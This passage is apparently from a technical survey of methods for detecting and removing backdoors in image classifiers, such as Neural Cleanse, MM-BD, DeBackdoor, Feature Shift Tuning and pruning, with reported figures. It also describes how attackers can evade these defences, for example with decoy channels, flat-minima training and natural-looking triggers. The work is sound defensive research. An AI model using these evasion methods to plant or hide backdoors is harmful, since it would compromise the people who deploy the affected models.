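The search can still detect a backdoor when its trigger is stronger than necessary. Xiang and colleagues trained models with a chessboard trigger six times as strong, and the search recovered chessboards of about a twelfth of that strength that still triggered the backdoor. The patterns it found for clean pairs were more than ten times stronger than the recovered chessboards.

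### Visible objects and two-class models

A backdoor trigger can be a visible object, such as a tennis ball lying next to a dog, rather than a faint pattern added to the image. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) deals with such objects, which an attacker can place wherever they look natural in each picture. This kind of trigger may need a larger change to the image than the natural changes between clean classes, so a test based on the size of the change would miss it.

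They therefore measure the largest share of images from one class that a pattern can move to another. The method assumes that the trigger works at different positions in the image and survives small alterations. An attacker has good reason to train a physical trigger to do both. When they trained a model with the object always in the same corner, moving it by one row or column of pixels at test time greatly weakened the attack. A digital attacker who can control the position exactly has less need for this flexibility, so the method is less suited to that case.

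Neural Cleanse fails on two-class models, such as a classifier that separates defective parts from good ones, for a simpler reason. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The anomaly index is therefore 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the sizes are.

In later work, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis compared images instead of classes. Their test finds the smallest change that makes the model misclassify one image, then adds that change to another image of the same class. In a clean model, the change usually fails on the second image because it was fitted to the first. In a backdoored model, the smallest change tends to resemble the trigger, so it works on both. The test flags a class when more than half of the changes also work on the second image. Because that threshold comes from theory and not from the other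 classes, the method also works when several classes are targets. It assumes that, for most images of the class, the trigger is the easiest way to make the model predict the target class.

### Searching among the network's features

WaNet's distortion is hard to represent as a patch or a fixed added pattern, because its effect on each pixel depends on the image. Its effect inside the network may be much simpler. Each layer turns the image into a set of numbers called features, and a backdoor must change some of them to change the classifier's answer.

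Xiang and colleagues demonstrated the advantage with a small change to their search by pairs. They added the pattern to the output of the network's first layer instead of to the pixels. This version detected all 50 chessboard backdoors and 22 of the 25 four-pixel ones, and flagged no clean models. Their pixel search had missed a trigger that replaced a patch of the image, but this version detected it.

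Later methods examine the network's internal features, and each makes a different assumption about how a backdoor affects them. FeatureRE, from 2022, assumes that triggered images share nearly the same values in a small group of features. It trains a second network to alter images slightly so that those features take on similar values and the classifier outputs the target class. The alteration can vary from image to image, so the method can represent triggers that distort the image.

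UNICORN, from 2023, searches for a space in which the trigger is simple instead of fixing that space in advance. It learns a reversible transformation of the image together with a mask and pattern, applies the mask and pattern to the transformed image, and converts the result back into a picture. The transformation may do nothing if the trigger is an ordinary patch, but for a distortion it has to produce a representation in which the trigger amounts to replacing some of the values. UNICORN assumes that such a representation exists and that the search can find it.

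BTI-DBF (2024) first uses trusted images to find the features that are enough for correct answers, and treats the rest as possible carriers of a backdoor. It then trains a generator to alter images so that the first group of features stays the same and the second group changes. If the model assigns most of the altered images to one class, that class is the suspected target. The method doesn't need a separate search for every class, which saves time on large models. However, it assumes that clean and backdoor features are separable, so an attacker can weaken it by making them overlap.

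BAN, also from 2024, both separates the network's features and changes its weights slightly in whatever direction most increases errors on trusted images. The assumption is that a backdoored network is unusually sensitive to such changes, and that its errors fall mostly in the target class because the backdoor makes that class easy to reach. A clean network should make fewer errors or spread them more evenly across classes.

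These searches can represent more triggers than a mask and a pattern can, but they also make false alarms harder to avoid. A generator that can alter a picture in any way might learn to add some features of the target class, which would make a clean model predict that class too. The test therefore needs limits on how far the altered picture may differ from the original, and the defender has to choose them without knowing how strong the trigger is.

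### Tests that need few clean images or none

MM-BD, which Xiang, Miller and Kesidis developed with Hang Wang, needs no trusted images at all because it doesn't look for a trigger. A classifier gives each class a raw score z before it turns the scores into probabilities. For each class t, MM-BD searches over all possible inputs, including ones that look like noise, for the largest lead that the class can have over its nearest rival:

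$$
M_t=\max_x\Big[z_t(x)-\max_{k\neq t}z_k(x)\Big]
$$

MM-BD is based on the idea that training on many images with the same trigger and label pushes the target class's score unusually high and holds the other scores down. It fits a distribution to the classes' score leads, leaving out the largest. It then flags the model if the largest lead is improbable under that distribution, after allowing for the number of classes.

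This test doesn't depend on the trigger's form, so it works for patches, faint patterns and distortions. However, it works only if the backdoor gave one class an unusually large lead over the others. An attacker who controls the training can keep that lead small, and a class that is naturally easy to recognise may have a large lead without any backdoor. The defender also needs access to the model's gradients and enough classes for comparison.

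*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) considers a defender who can only submit images to the model and read the probabilities it returns, for instance because the supplier offers it as an online service. Without the weights, the defender can't compute gradients, so the method tries changes to a trigger and keeps the useful ones. It evaluates each trigger on a batch of 32 clean images.

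Judging by ASR alone would give the search too little guidance, because a small improvement in the trigger often changes no answers. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version:

$$
\mathrm{cASR}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\delta(x)}}
$$

Here b is the number of images and δ(x) is the probability of the target class on the triggered image minus that of its strongest rival. The number λ controls how closely the result follows the ordinary ASR. Suppose λ is 10 and a trigger gives the target a probability of 0.3 and the rival 0.6. That image contributes 0.05 to the average. If a small change to the trigger moves the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.5, the classifier still predicts the rival, but the contribution rises to 0.27, which shows that the search is getting closer.

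DeBackdoor searches for each trigger by simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes small random changes, such as moving a patch or altering one of its pixels. It always keeps changes that improve the trigger. Early on, it also often keeps changes that make the trigger worse, which lets it escape local optima, but it does this less as the search goes on. With 10,000 steps, searching for one class's trigger took about a minute on one graphics processor. The method flags a model if it finds a trigger with a smoothed ASR above 95%. This threshold doesn't depend on the other classes, so having many target classes can't prevent detection by shifting the median.

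The defender has to supply templates for the possible kinds of trigger, such as patches, blended patterns, colour filters and distortions. For WaNet, the method searches for the distortion's settings. Popovic and colleagues compare this to antivirus software, because a new type of trigger may go undetected until someone writes a template for it. The method did well on triggers its templates covered and scored higher than all 39 entries in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. For patches with a single source class, it caught 88% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models with false alarms on 4% of clean ones, while Neural Cleanse caught 7%.

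The fixed threshold is less reliable than these results suggest. The LIRA attack trains a network to produce faint noise for each image. Popovic and colleagues report that DeBackdoor separates LIRA models perfectly from clean ones, because every backdoored model scores higher than every clean one. But on CIFAR-10 the backdoored models averaged a smoothed ASR of only 75%, compared with 15.8% for the clean ones. A threshold of 95% would miss many of them, and a defender with only one model wouldn't know that a lower threshold would be better.

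| Method | What it assumes about the backdoor | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The trigger covers a small area and works on all other classes, and few classes are targets | Weights, clean images |
| Xiang and colleagues, faint triggers | The trigger is a weak pattern, and there is one target | Weights, clean images of each class |
| Xiang and colleagues, visible objects | The trigger works at many positions and survives small alterations | Weights, clean images of each class |
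| Two-class test | The trigger is the easiest change for most images of a class | Weights, clean images |
| FeatureRE | Triggered images agree on a small group of features | Weights, clean images |
| UNICORN | The trigger is a mask and pattern in some representation | Weights, clean images |
| BTI-DBF | Clean and backdoor features are separable | Weights, clean images |
| BAN | Small weight changes push clean images to the target | Weights, clean images |
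| MM-BD | The target class has an inflated lead over its rivals | Weights |
| DeBackdoor | The trigger fits a known template and has a high ASR | Query access, about 32 clean images |

### Backdoors with no pattern to recover

Some backdoors meet none of these assumptions about triggers. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies a supplier who adds a whole category of unrelated pictures to the training pictures for one class. A road-sign classifier might learn to label pictures of a certain landmark "speed limit". The backdoor is triggered by unaltered pictures, so there may be no common change for a search to recover. Berta and colleagues found that general detectors don't work well on such backdoors.

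In their own method, an inspector orders a model from the supplier and specifies the training data and procedure. The inspector then trains fewer than 30 models in the same way, some clean and some backdoored, and checks whether the supplier's model behaves more like the clean ones. This could work for an authority that tests suppliers, but it doesn't help someone who downloaded a model and can't retrain it.

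A semantic trigger can also be a feature within a familiar class. Searches have more success with these triggers because they can imitate the feature by changing the picture, which may not be possible when the trigger is an unrelated picture. Popovic and colleagues tested models that misclassified pictures of rams only when the ram stood in a green meadow. DeBackdoor detected all of these models without false alarms, but Neural Cleanse detected none.

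### Shortcuts in clean models

Clean models have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. Ordinary training is enough to leave a model vulnerable to a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that misleads it on most inputs. *Pick your Poison* (2023) tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and the search found a trigger with a high success rate for any class, including those without a backdoor. The trigger for the CIFAR-10 class "airplane" looked like an airplane, so the model was correct to classify the altered picture as one.

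Some classes are easier for a trigger search to reach than others. When Popovic and colleagues applied DeBackdoor to clean models, the searches kept converging on one class in three of four datasets. For handwritten digits that class was 8, probably because a few extra strokes turn many other digits into an 8. The templates allowed patches of up to 10 × 10 pixels on 28 × 28 images, large enough to redraw the digit. In backdoored digit models with a patch trigger, whenever the method identified the wrong target, it was 8.

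The basic safeguard is to compare the sizes of the changes needed to make the model assign images to another class. In a clean model, moving every image of a class takes a much larger change than moving one, so a small change that moves them all is suspicious. This comparison fails when two classes are naturally similar. If the model already mistakes some cars for trucks, for example, moving the remaining cars to trucks takes a smaller change than moving cars to frogs. Xiang and colleagues estimate how much the existing mistakes reduce the change needed and add that amount to the measured size before testing it. The correction depends on visible mistakes, and they concede that two classes can be similar even if the model doesn't often confuse them.

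Limiting the trigger's size also helps, because a patch can change one digit into another if it covers the centre of the digit, but not if it is confined to a corner. The position of the recovered trigger can be another clue. On clean digit models, DeBackdoor's patches gathered in the middle of the image, where the digit is.

Inspecting the recovered trigger helps, but it cannot settle whether the model has a backdoor. A white square in the corner of a road sign is suspicious because it has no natural connection to the class "speed limit", whereas an airplane-shaped pattern may simply be a feature of the class "airplane". An attacker can exploit this distinction, as in Narcissus, where the trigger strengthens the features of the target class and so would probably look natural to an inspector.

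Natural shortcuts may also deserve serious attention. Wang and colleagues argue that the clean classes their method flagged were easier to attack than the others, and Popovic and colleagues count a highly effective trigger as a vulnerability whether or not anyone planted it. If a sticker makes a car's classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs, the danger is about the same whatever the cause. But the cause affects what the defender does next, because a planted backdoor is a reason to distrust the supplier and everything else it provided, while a natural shortcut would probably appear in another supplier's model too.

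### Reading the result

A positive result is convincing when the recovered trigger is far smaller than those for the other classes, after allowing for the number of classes, and still works on trusted images not used in the search. If the defender can get an independently sourced model for the same task, they should test the trigger on that model too. A trigger that relies on a natural shortcut will often work on both models, but an arbitrary square shouldn't. A trigger that passes these checks is good evidence of a backdoor and its target class, and the defender can use it in a repair.

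The value of a negative result depends on the assumptions behind the test. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the test flags 10% of clean models. If the test catches 90% of the backdoors an attacker might plausibly use, a negative result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches only 20% of them, the chance is still 9%. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, Neural Cleanse's detection rate ranged from 16% to 100%, depending on the trigger and the number of source classes, so a negative result can be strong evidence that a model is clean or almost no evidence at all. A method can't certify that a model is clean unless it comes with a mathematical guarantee for a defined set of triggers.

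The best approach is to run tests that make different assumptions. Combining Neural Cleanse with MM-BD is better than running two searches for a small patch, and a search over pairs of source and target classes covers triggers that work on only one source class. Each extra test adds false alarms. Three independent tests that each flag 5% of clean models would together flag about 14%, so the defender should decide in advance how strong the evidence from any one test must be to flag a model.

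Many results will be ambiguous, such as an index just above 2, several flagged classes, or a trigger that resembles its target. Repeating the search with a new random start and different trusted images shows whether the result is stable. If it is, the defender should look at the masks, since several small, similar patches could mean several targets. The trigger may also be a legitimate watermark, a secret input pattern that produces a chosen answer, which some developers add so that they can later prove ownership of the model. Popovic and colleagues point out that such a watermark behaves exactly like a backdoor, and that DeBackdoor may flag it. The supplier can explain what the pattern is for, but anyone who learns it can use it to control the model's answer.

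If the doubt remains and the defender can't replace the model, it makes sense to treat the result as positive. Wang and colleagues found that repairing classes their test had flagged by mistake reduced clean accuracy by less than 1%, a minor loss compared with leaving a working backdoor in place.

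## Repairing a classifier by fine-tuning and pruning

Some repairs don't reconstruct the trigger, so they suit a defender whose test flagged a model without recovering a usable pattern. They retrain the model on the trusted set, remove some of its channels (units of a convolutional layer that each detect one feature across the whole image), or do both. The defender hopes to disable the backdoor before damaging the model's ordinary abilities. Researchers have tested these repairs mostly on CIFAR-10, where 5% of the training data is 2,500 images. Most of the methods date from 2018 to 2023, and some newer attacks still work after these repairs.

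### Why plain fine-tuning can leave the backdoor in place

Plain fine-tuning continues the ordinary training on correctly labelled trusted images. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight did. For a weight that connects neuron j in the last hidden layer to the score of class k, the gradient on one image is

$$
\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_{kj}}=(p_k-y_k)\,a_j
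$$

Here p is the probability that the model gives class k, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and a is the neuron's activation. If a neuron responds only to a yellow square, its activation is zero on every clean road sign, so the gradient of the loss is zero and doesn't change this weight during fine-tuning. The error p − y can also be close to zero. When the model gives a clean stop sign a 99% probability of being a stop sign, the error is at most 0.01 in magnitude for any class, so the weight hardly changes even if the neuron is active.

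Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured these gradients in a CIFAR-10 classifier with a Blended backdoor. Fine-tuning for 100 epochs on 2,500 clean images reduced the ASR only from 97.71% to 82.22%, while CA fell from 93.44% to 92.48%. The gradients were tiny for all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, and about the same size for the neurons most affected by the trigger as for the others. If dormant neurons were the main problem, the affected ones should have had smaller gradients. The more likely cause is that the model had little left to learn from images it already classified correctly.

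How well fine-tuning works depends heavily on the attack. In the same tests, with a poisoning rate of 10%, fine-tuning cut the ASR to 1.70% for BadNets and 1.26% for WaNet. The ASR was still 93.89% for LF, whose trigger is a smooth pattern, and 90.04% for SSBA, which generates a different faint pattern for every image. More data didn't reliably help. Against the Trojan attack, whose trigger strongly activates chosen neurons, the ASR after fine-tuning was 99.70% with 500 images, 35.50% with 2,500 and 99.61% with 5,000.

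The main choice in fine-tuning is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A higher rate moves the weights further from the backdoored solution but also lowers clean accuracy (CA) more.

### Low poisoning rates and Feature Shift Tuning

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that a backdoor can be harder to remove when it was planted with fewer poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed BadNets, Blended and SSBA when the poisoning rate was 10% or more, but failed at 5% and below. At 1%, it left BadNets with an ASR of 99.83% and Blended with 82.36%. The result for Blended at 10% conflicts with that of Zhu and colleagues, who did not remove it. Min, Qin and colleagues tried learning rates up to 0.03, while Zhu and colleagues used 0.01. The two groups also used slightly different networks, and neither group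 tested which difference matters.

Min and colleagues explain the effect of the poisoning rate by examining the features that reach the model's last layer. At a rate of 10%, the features of triggered images formed a cluster far from those of genuine images of the target class. Retraining only the last layer, known as linear probing, was enough to stop the model from assigning that cluster to the target. At 1%, the features of triggered images were mixed with those of genuine ones. No change to the last layer could reject the triggered images without also rejecting genuine ones, so the repair had to change the features themselves.

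This explanation rests partly on two-dimensional plots of features that have hundreds of dimensions, and such plots can be misleading. An experiment by Min and colleagues provides better support. They replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it, and trained the rest of the network to fit it, which forces the features to change. Across four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the average ASR fell from 89.94% to 15.11%, compared with 74.36% after plain fine-tuning and 90.91% after linear probing. CA fell by almost three points because the last layer was never trained.

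Feature Shift Tuning lets the last layer learn but pushes it away from its old weights. It starts with a random last layer w and trains the whole network to minimise

$$
\min_{\theta,w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(w^{\top}\phi_\theta(x),y)\big]+\alpha\langle w,w_0\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert w\rVert=\lVert w_0\rVert
$$

The function φ, with weights θ, turns an image into features. The backdoored last layer is w₀, and the new one is w. Since w and w₀ have the same length, the penalty depends only on the angle between them. It is largest when w matches w₀ and smallest when they point in opposite directions. Without the fixed length, the optimiser could lower the penalty indefinitely by making w larger. As w turns away from w₀, the features have to shift for the model to keep classifying clean images correctly.

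With 1,000 trusted images, ten epochs and α set to 0.2, Min and colleagues repaired 19 CIFAR-10 models poisoned at rates from 0.3% to 5%. The average ASR fell from 87.81% to 0.52%, and the highest ASR after repair was 3.07%. Average CA fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. Even with 50 images, five per class, the overall ASR was below 2%.

The repair lowered CA more for a large pre-trained network. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it cut the average ASR from 95.41% to 0.19% but reduced CA from 85.22% to 79.67%. This is probably because moving the features also discards some of what the network learned in pre-training.

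The most important setting is α. On CIFAR-10, every value tested from 0.1 upwards kept the ASR below 4% and lowered CA by less than 1.5 points. But Min and colleagues used 0.001 on Tiny-ImageNet, 200 times less than on CIFAR-10, so a defender with a new kind of model has a wide range to search. The network's design also matters. VGG19 ends in several layers instead of one, and the repair failed on it until they applied the penalty to all of those layers.

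### Fine-tuning towards flat minima

FT-SAM, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, tackles the small gradients directly. Before each step, it shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on trusted images, and it computes the gradient there. A model that makes few errors at its current weights may make many at the shifted ones, which gives training something to correct. The objective is

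$$
\min_{w}\;\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\;L(w+\epsilon)
$$

Here L is the loss on the trusted set, ε is the shift, ρ limits its size, and T is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights. A solution is a flat minimum, a region where the loss stays low when the weights change somewhat.

The matrix T allows large weights to move further. If g is the gradient, the shift is approximately

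$$
\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T_w^{2}\,g}{\lVert T_w\,g\rVert_2}
$$

so for equal gradients, a weight of 2.0 moves 400 times as far as a weight of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues chose this scaling because the neurons most affected by the trigger tended to have large weights. FT-SAM changed those neurons most, while plain fine-tuning left them almost as they were.

Zhu and colleagues repaired ten CIFAR-10 models trained on data with a 10% poisoning rate, using 2,500 trusted images and a ρ of 2. The average ASR fell from 95.71% to 2.47%. The average CA rose from 91.24% to 92.10% because retraining improved two models that had started at about 84.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, with ρ set to 8, the ASR fell from 89.64% to 1.16% and the CA fell from 56.35% to 52.18%.

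Later results for FT-SAM are less favourable. Min and colleagues tested a simplified version at lower poisoning rates and found an average ASR of 22.09%, even after raising ρ from 2 to 8 on CIFAR-10. A 2024 attack called SBL trains the backdoor into a flat region from the start, which removes much of the reason to expect FT-SAM to work. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that FT-SAM left an SBL version of BadNets with an ASR of about 60%, although CA was above 92%.

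### Copying the attention of a fine-tuned teacher

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) uses fine-tuning twice. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on the trusted set, then uses this copy as the teacher and the original model as the student. The student learns to classify the same trusted images correctly while matching the teacher's attention maps on them.

An attention map shows how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image. One way to compute it is to add up the squared activations of all the layer's channels at that position. If A is the map at layer l, the student minimises

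$$
\ell_{\text{class}}+\beta\sum_{l}\left\lVert\frac{A^{l}_{\text{teacher}}}{\lVert A^{l}_{\text{teacher}}\rVert_2}-\frac{A^{l}_{\text{student}}}{\lVert A^{l}_{\text{student}}\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2
$$

The number β sets how closely the student must follow the teacher. The second term can change the student even on images it already classifies correctly, if the two maps differ.

Distillation depends on fine-tuning having weakened the backdoor in the teacher. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with 2,500 images, distillation cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the Trojan attack to 5.77%, compared with 35.50% for fine-tuning alone. It did little better than fine-tuning against the LF and SSBA attacks, on which fine-tuning had almost no effect, leaving ASRs of 75.47% and 70.77%. After distillation, clean accuracy averaged 91.49% and ASR averaged 23.69%.

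*Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also reports that the original method leaves a noticeable ASR and lowers accuracy. Its version trains the student to match the relationships between attention maps as well as the maps themselves. Against six attacks, this lowered the ASR by up to 94.85% more and improved CA by up to 3.23%. Both figures are best cases and don't show the typical gain.

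### Pruning channels that are dormant on clean images

If a backdoor uses channels that clean images never activate, the defender can disable it by removing those channels. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) ranks channels by their average activation on trusted images and removes the least active first, until accuracy on those images falls by more than the defender will accept. Fine-tuning then recovers some of the lost accuracy.

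In the original experiments, this removed targeted backdoors completely in most cases. It only cut the attacker's success rate from 99% to 29% for a traffic-sign backdoor whose trigger caused wrong answers with no single target class.

The premise fails when the backdoor uses channels that clean images also activate. An attacker can arrange this by removing the dormant channels before planting the backdoor, then putting them back as decoys. Pruning then removes the decoys, and fine-tuning has to remove the backdoor. Against such an attack, fine-tuning alone did as well as pruning and fine-tuning together. This would be expected if the backdoor's channels were active on clean images, because they would then receive gradients during fine-tuning.

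The premise can also fail against ordinary attacks. Zhu and colleagues pruned five CIFAR-10 models, each with a different backdoor (BadNets, Blended, LF and two others), without fine-tuning them afterwards. Pruning lowered each model's CA by 9 to 12 points and left every ASR above 97%. But pruning followed by fine-tuning cut the ASR of Blended to 8.32%, compared with 82.22% for fine-tuning alone. A pruned model makes more mistakes on clean images, which probably produces larger gradients during fine-tuning.

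Pruning before fine-tuning can also make the outcome worse. Label-Consistent is a clean-label attack that makes the poisoned images hard to recognise so that the network relies on the trigger. Fine-tuning alone reduced its attack success rate to 10.76%, but Fine-Pruning left it at 78.72%.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) looks for sensitive neurons instead of dormant ones. It assumes that small changes to the neurons behind a backdoor can make the model misclassify images without the trigger. BAN, a detection method from 2024, relies on a similar sensitivity.

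The method first gives every neuron two numbers, δ for its weights and ξ for its bias, the constant it adds to its input. A δ of 0.4 makes the neuron's weights 40% larger. It then searches within a limit η for the values that most increase the loss on trusted images.

It also gives every neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. All the masks start at 1, and training lowers them where this protects the model against the harmful changes. The network's own weights stay fixed. The full objective is

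$$
\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\eta,\eta]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]
$$

Here w and b are the weights and biases, n is the number of neurons, and α balances accuracy without the changes against accuracy with them. The method alternates between finding harmful changes and updating the masks. Finally, it zeroes the weights of every neuron whose mask is below a threshold and leaves the others unchanged.

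The threshold matters most, because a low one may leave the backdoor in place and a high one removes neurons that the model needs. With 2,500 trusted images, Zhu and colleagues measured an average CA of 90.80% and an average ASR of 30.12%, but ASR varied widely by attack. It fell to 0.18% for Label-Consistent and was still 97.24% for SIG.

Min and colleagues report a much lower average ASR of 7.90% with only 1,000 images. However, they tried thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 and reported results with a low ASR and acceptable CA. A defender without the trigger can't measure ASR, so they couldn't choose a threshold this way. Even with this selection, the method left one Label-Consistent model with an ASR of 98.17%.

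Adversarial Neuron Pruning also depends on the type of network, because its published code works only on batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of channels. Min and colleagues couldn't apply it directly to their transformer, which lacks those layers.

### Pruning from the weights alone

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) removes suspicious channels without using any images. It relies on the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a channel's output can change when its input changes. If C is the constant for channel k and F is the channel's output, then for any two inputs

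$$
|F_k(x)-F_k(x')|\le C_k\lVert x-x'\rVert
$$

For a single neuron that computes a weighted sum, the constant is the length of its weight vector. A faint pattern of strength 0.1 can change the neuron's output by at most 0.1 if that length is 1, and by at most 0.5 if it is 5. A channel with an unusually high constant could therefore turn a barely visible trigger into a strong signal.

The method uses the weights to compute an upper bound on each channel's constant, compares the channels within each layer, and prunes those whose bounds are far above the layer's average. The paper found that the trigger changed the outputs of channels with high constants the most. Zhu and colleagues' finding about large weights is consistent with this.

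Adversarial Neuron Pruning measures how changes to a neuron affect the loss on real images, so it can identify neurons that the model needs. Channel-Lipschitz pruning can't do this, and it may remove a sensitive channel that the model needs. It also can't find a backdoor that the attacker has spread over many channels with ordinary Lipschitz constants. Even so, the paper reports results as good as those of the best defences that use clean data. The critical setting is the cut-off for pruning, and a defender with trusted images can use them to measure how much each cut-off lowers CA.

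### Mixing the model with a rearranged copy of itself

Peng and colleagues' method uses the fact that neurons within a layer can be reordered, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, without changing the network's output. But averaging the original network with a reordered copy mixes the weights of unrelated neurons, which damages both the backdoor and the model's normal behaviour. Training on clean images can then restore the normal behaviour without restoring the backdoor.

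The method first rearranges a copy so that its neurons match the original's as poorly as possible. It then connects the two sets of weights by a curve:

$$
\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_A+2t(1-t)\theta_M+t^2\theta_B
$$

Training on trusted images adjusts θ_M so that models along the curve classify clean images well, while the backdoored model θ_A and its rearranged copy θ_B stay fixed. The model at t = 0.4 is the weighted average 0.36θ_A + 0.48θ_M + 0.16θ_B.

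This model has lost much of the backdoor but also some CA. A second stage rearranges its neurons to match the original's as closely as possible, trains another curve between the two models, and again takes the point at t = 0.4. One round is usually not enough, so Peng and colleagues run three for classifiers, with a little fine-tuning between rounds.

Peng and colleagues tested their method with 2,500 trusted CIFAR-10 images. Against a Blended backdoor with a 5% poisoning rate, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.61% to 10.53%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.66% to 90.14%. An older method, which connects the backdoored model to a fine-tuned copy without rearranging it, left the ASR at 99.01%, so the rearrangement seems to matter a great deal. Peng and colleagues count any ASR below 15% as a success, and their method met that standard against every attack they tried. However,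 an ASR just under 15% still means that about one triggered image in seven is classified as the target class.

The repair lowered CA more on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, where the drop was four to nine points on most models. The repair is also slow because it makes 1,200 passes through the trusted set (three rounds, two curves per round and 200 epochs per curve), compared with ten for Feature Shift Tuning. Raising t, up to 0.5, or running more rounds removes more of the backdoor but lowers CA further.

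Peng and colleagues prove that the rearrangement raises an upper bound on the loss for triggered images. A higher bound doesn't guarantee a higher loss, so the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

The method can use whatever training procedure produced the model, so it needs labelled images to repair an ordinary classifier but not an encoder trained without labels. Peng and colleagues tested it on an encoder produced with SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same picture. They evaluated the encoder by training a simple classifier on its output. The repair reduced the attack success rate from 99.65% to 4.44%, but clean accuracy also fell from 76.74% to 71.11%. For CLIP, they used a much larger trusted set of about 120,000 captioned images.

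### Choosing a setting without seeing the attack success rate

The table gives average results on CIFAR-10 for the repairs that use trusted images. The first five rows come from Zhu and colleagues' tests on the same ten models. The last two rows are for different models with lower poisoning rates, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Repair | Trusted images | Most important setting | CA before and after | ASR before and after |
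|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 2,500 | Learning rate | 91.2% → 91.8% | 95.7% → 38.8% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 2,500 | Weight on matching the teacher | 91.2% → 91.5% | 95.7% → 23.7% |
| Fine-Pruning | 2,500 | Number of channels removed | 91.2% → 92.1% | 95.7% → 21.7% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 2,500 | Pruning threshold | 91.2% → 90.8% | 95.7% → 30.1% |
| FT-SAM | 2,500 | Size of the weight shift, ρ | 91.2% → 92.1% | 95.7% → 2.5% |
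| Feature Shift Tuning (19 models) | 1,000 | Weight of the penalty, α | 94.1% → 93.1% | 87.8% → 0.5% |
| Weight-symmetry repair (16 models) | 2,500 | Point on the curve, t, and number of rounds | 93.2% → 90.5% | 88.5% → 5.5% |

A defender sees only a repaired model's clean accuracy (CA), not its attack success rate (ASR). In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the average CA after repair varied by only 1.3 points between methods, while the average ASR ranged from 2.5% to 38.8%. Fine-Pruning and FT-SAM had almost the same CA, but the ASR after Fine-Pruning was nearly nine times as high.

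A bad setting is easy to notice when it damages the model. Adversarial Neuron Pruning lowered one BadNets model's CA from 94.79% to 84.81%, so the defender would know to try a lower threshold. A failure is more dangerous when CA stays high, because the pruning appears to have worked. The Label-Consistent model that still had an ASR of 98.17% after pruning had a CA of 92.45%, only 2.4 points lower than before. Zhu and colleagues' pruned models show that a backdoor can also remain when CA falls.

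A defender could reasonably decide in advance how much CA to give up, then use the strongest setting within that limit. This makes sense for Feature Shift Tuning and weight-symmetry repair, where stronger settings generally removed more of the backdoor. The defender could also plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a spare copy of the model and find a setting that removes it, but attacks differ so much that the same setting might not remove the attacker's backdoor. If the earlier test recovered a trigger, measuring how often it still works after the repair is more informative than CA alone.

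## Repairing a classifier by unlearning simulated triggers

A defender can use a recovered trigger to repair the model as well as to check a repair. In a method called unlearning, the defender adds the trigger to trusted images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them so that it stops responding to the trigger. A backdoored model confidently mislabels triggered images, so this training has errors to correct, which plain fine-tuning lacks. The neurons that respond to the trigger are also active, so training changes their weights.

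The defender does not have the attacker's trigger, which would be the ideal training material, and has to train on a substitute. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the substitute.

### Training on a recovered trigger

Neural Cleanse applies the mask and pattern it recovered for the flagged class to trusted images, then fine-tunes the model on them with the correct labels. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, tested this repair on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 trusted images, a tenth as many as in the training set. It cut the ASR of BadNets from 98.28% to 8.76%, while CA fell from 84.94% to 83.42%. They treat an ASR of 10% as random guessing among ten classes, so the repair worked about as well as it could. It was less effective against distributed triggers, leaving the ASR at 33.96% for Blended and 46.88% for a smooth pattern.

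The repair also works less well with fewer images. Against one version of the Trojan attack, the ASR after repair was 6.53% with 2,500 images, 25.66% with 500 and 99.92% with 100.

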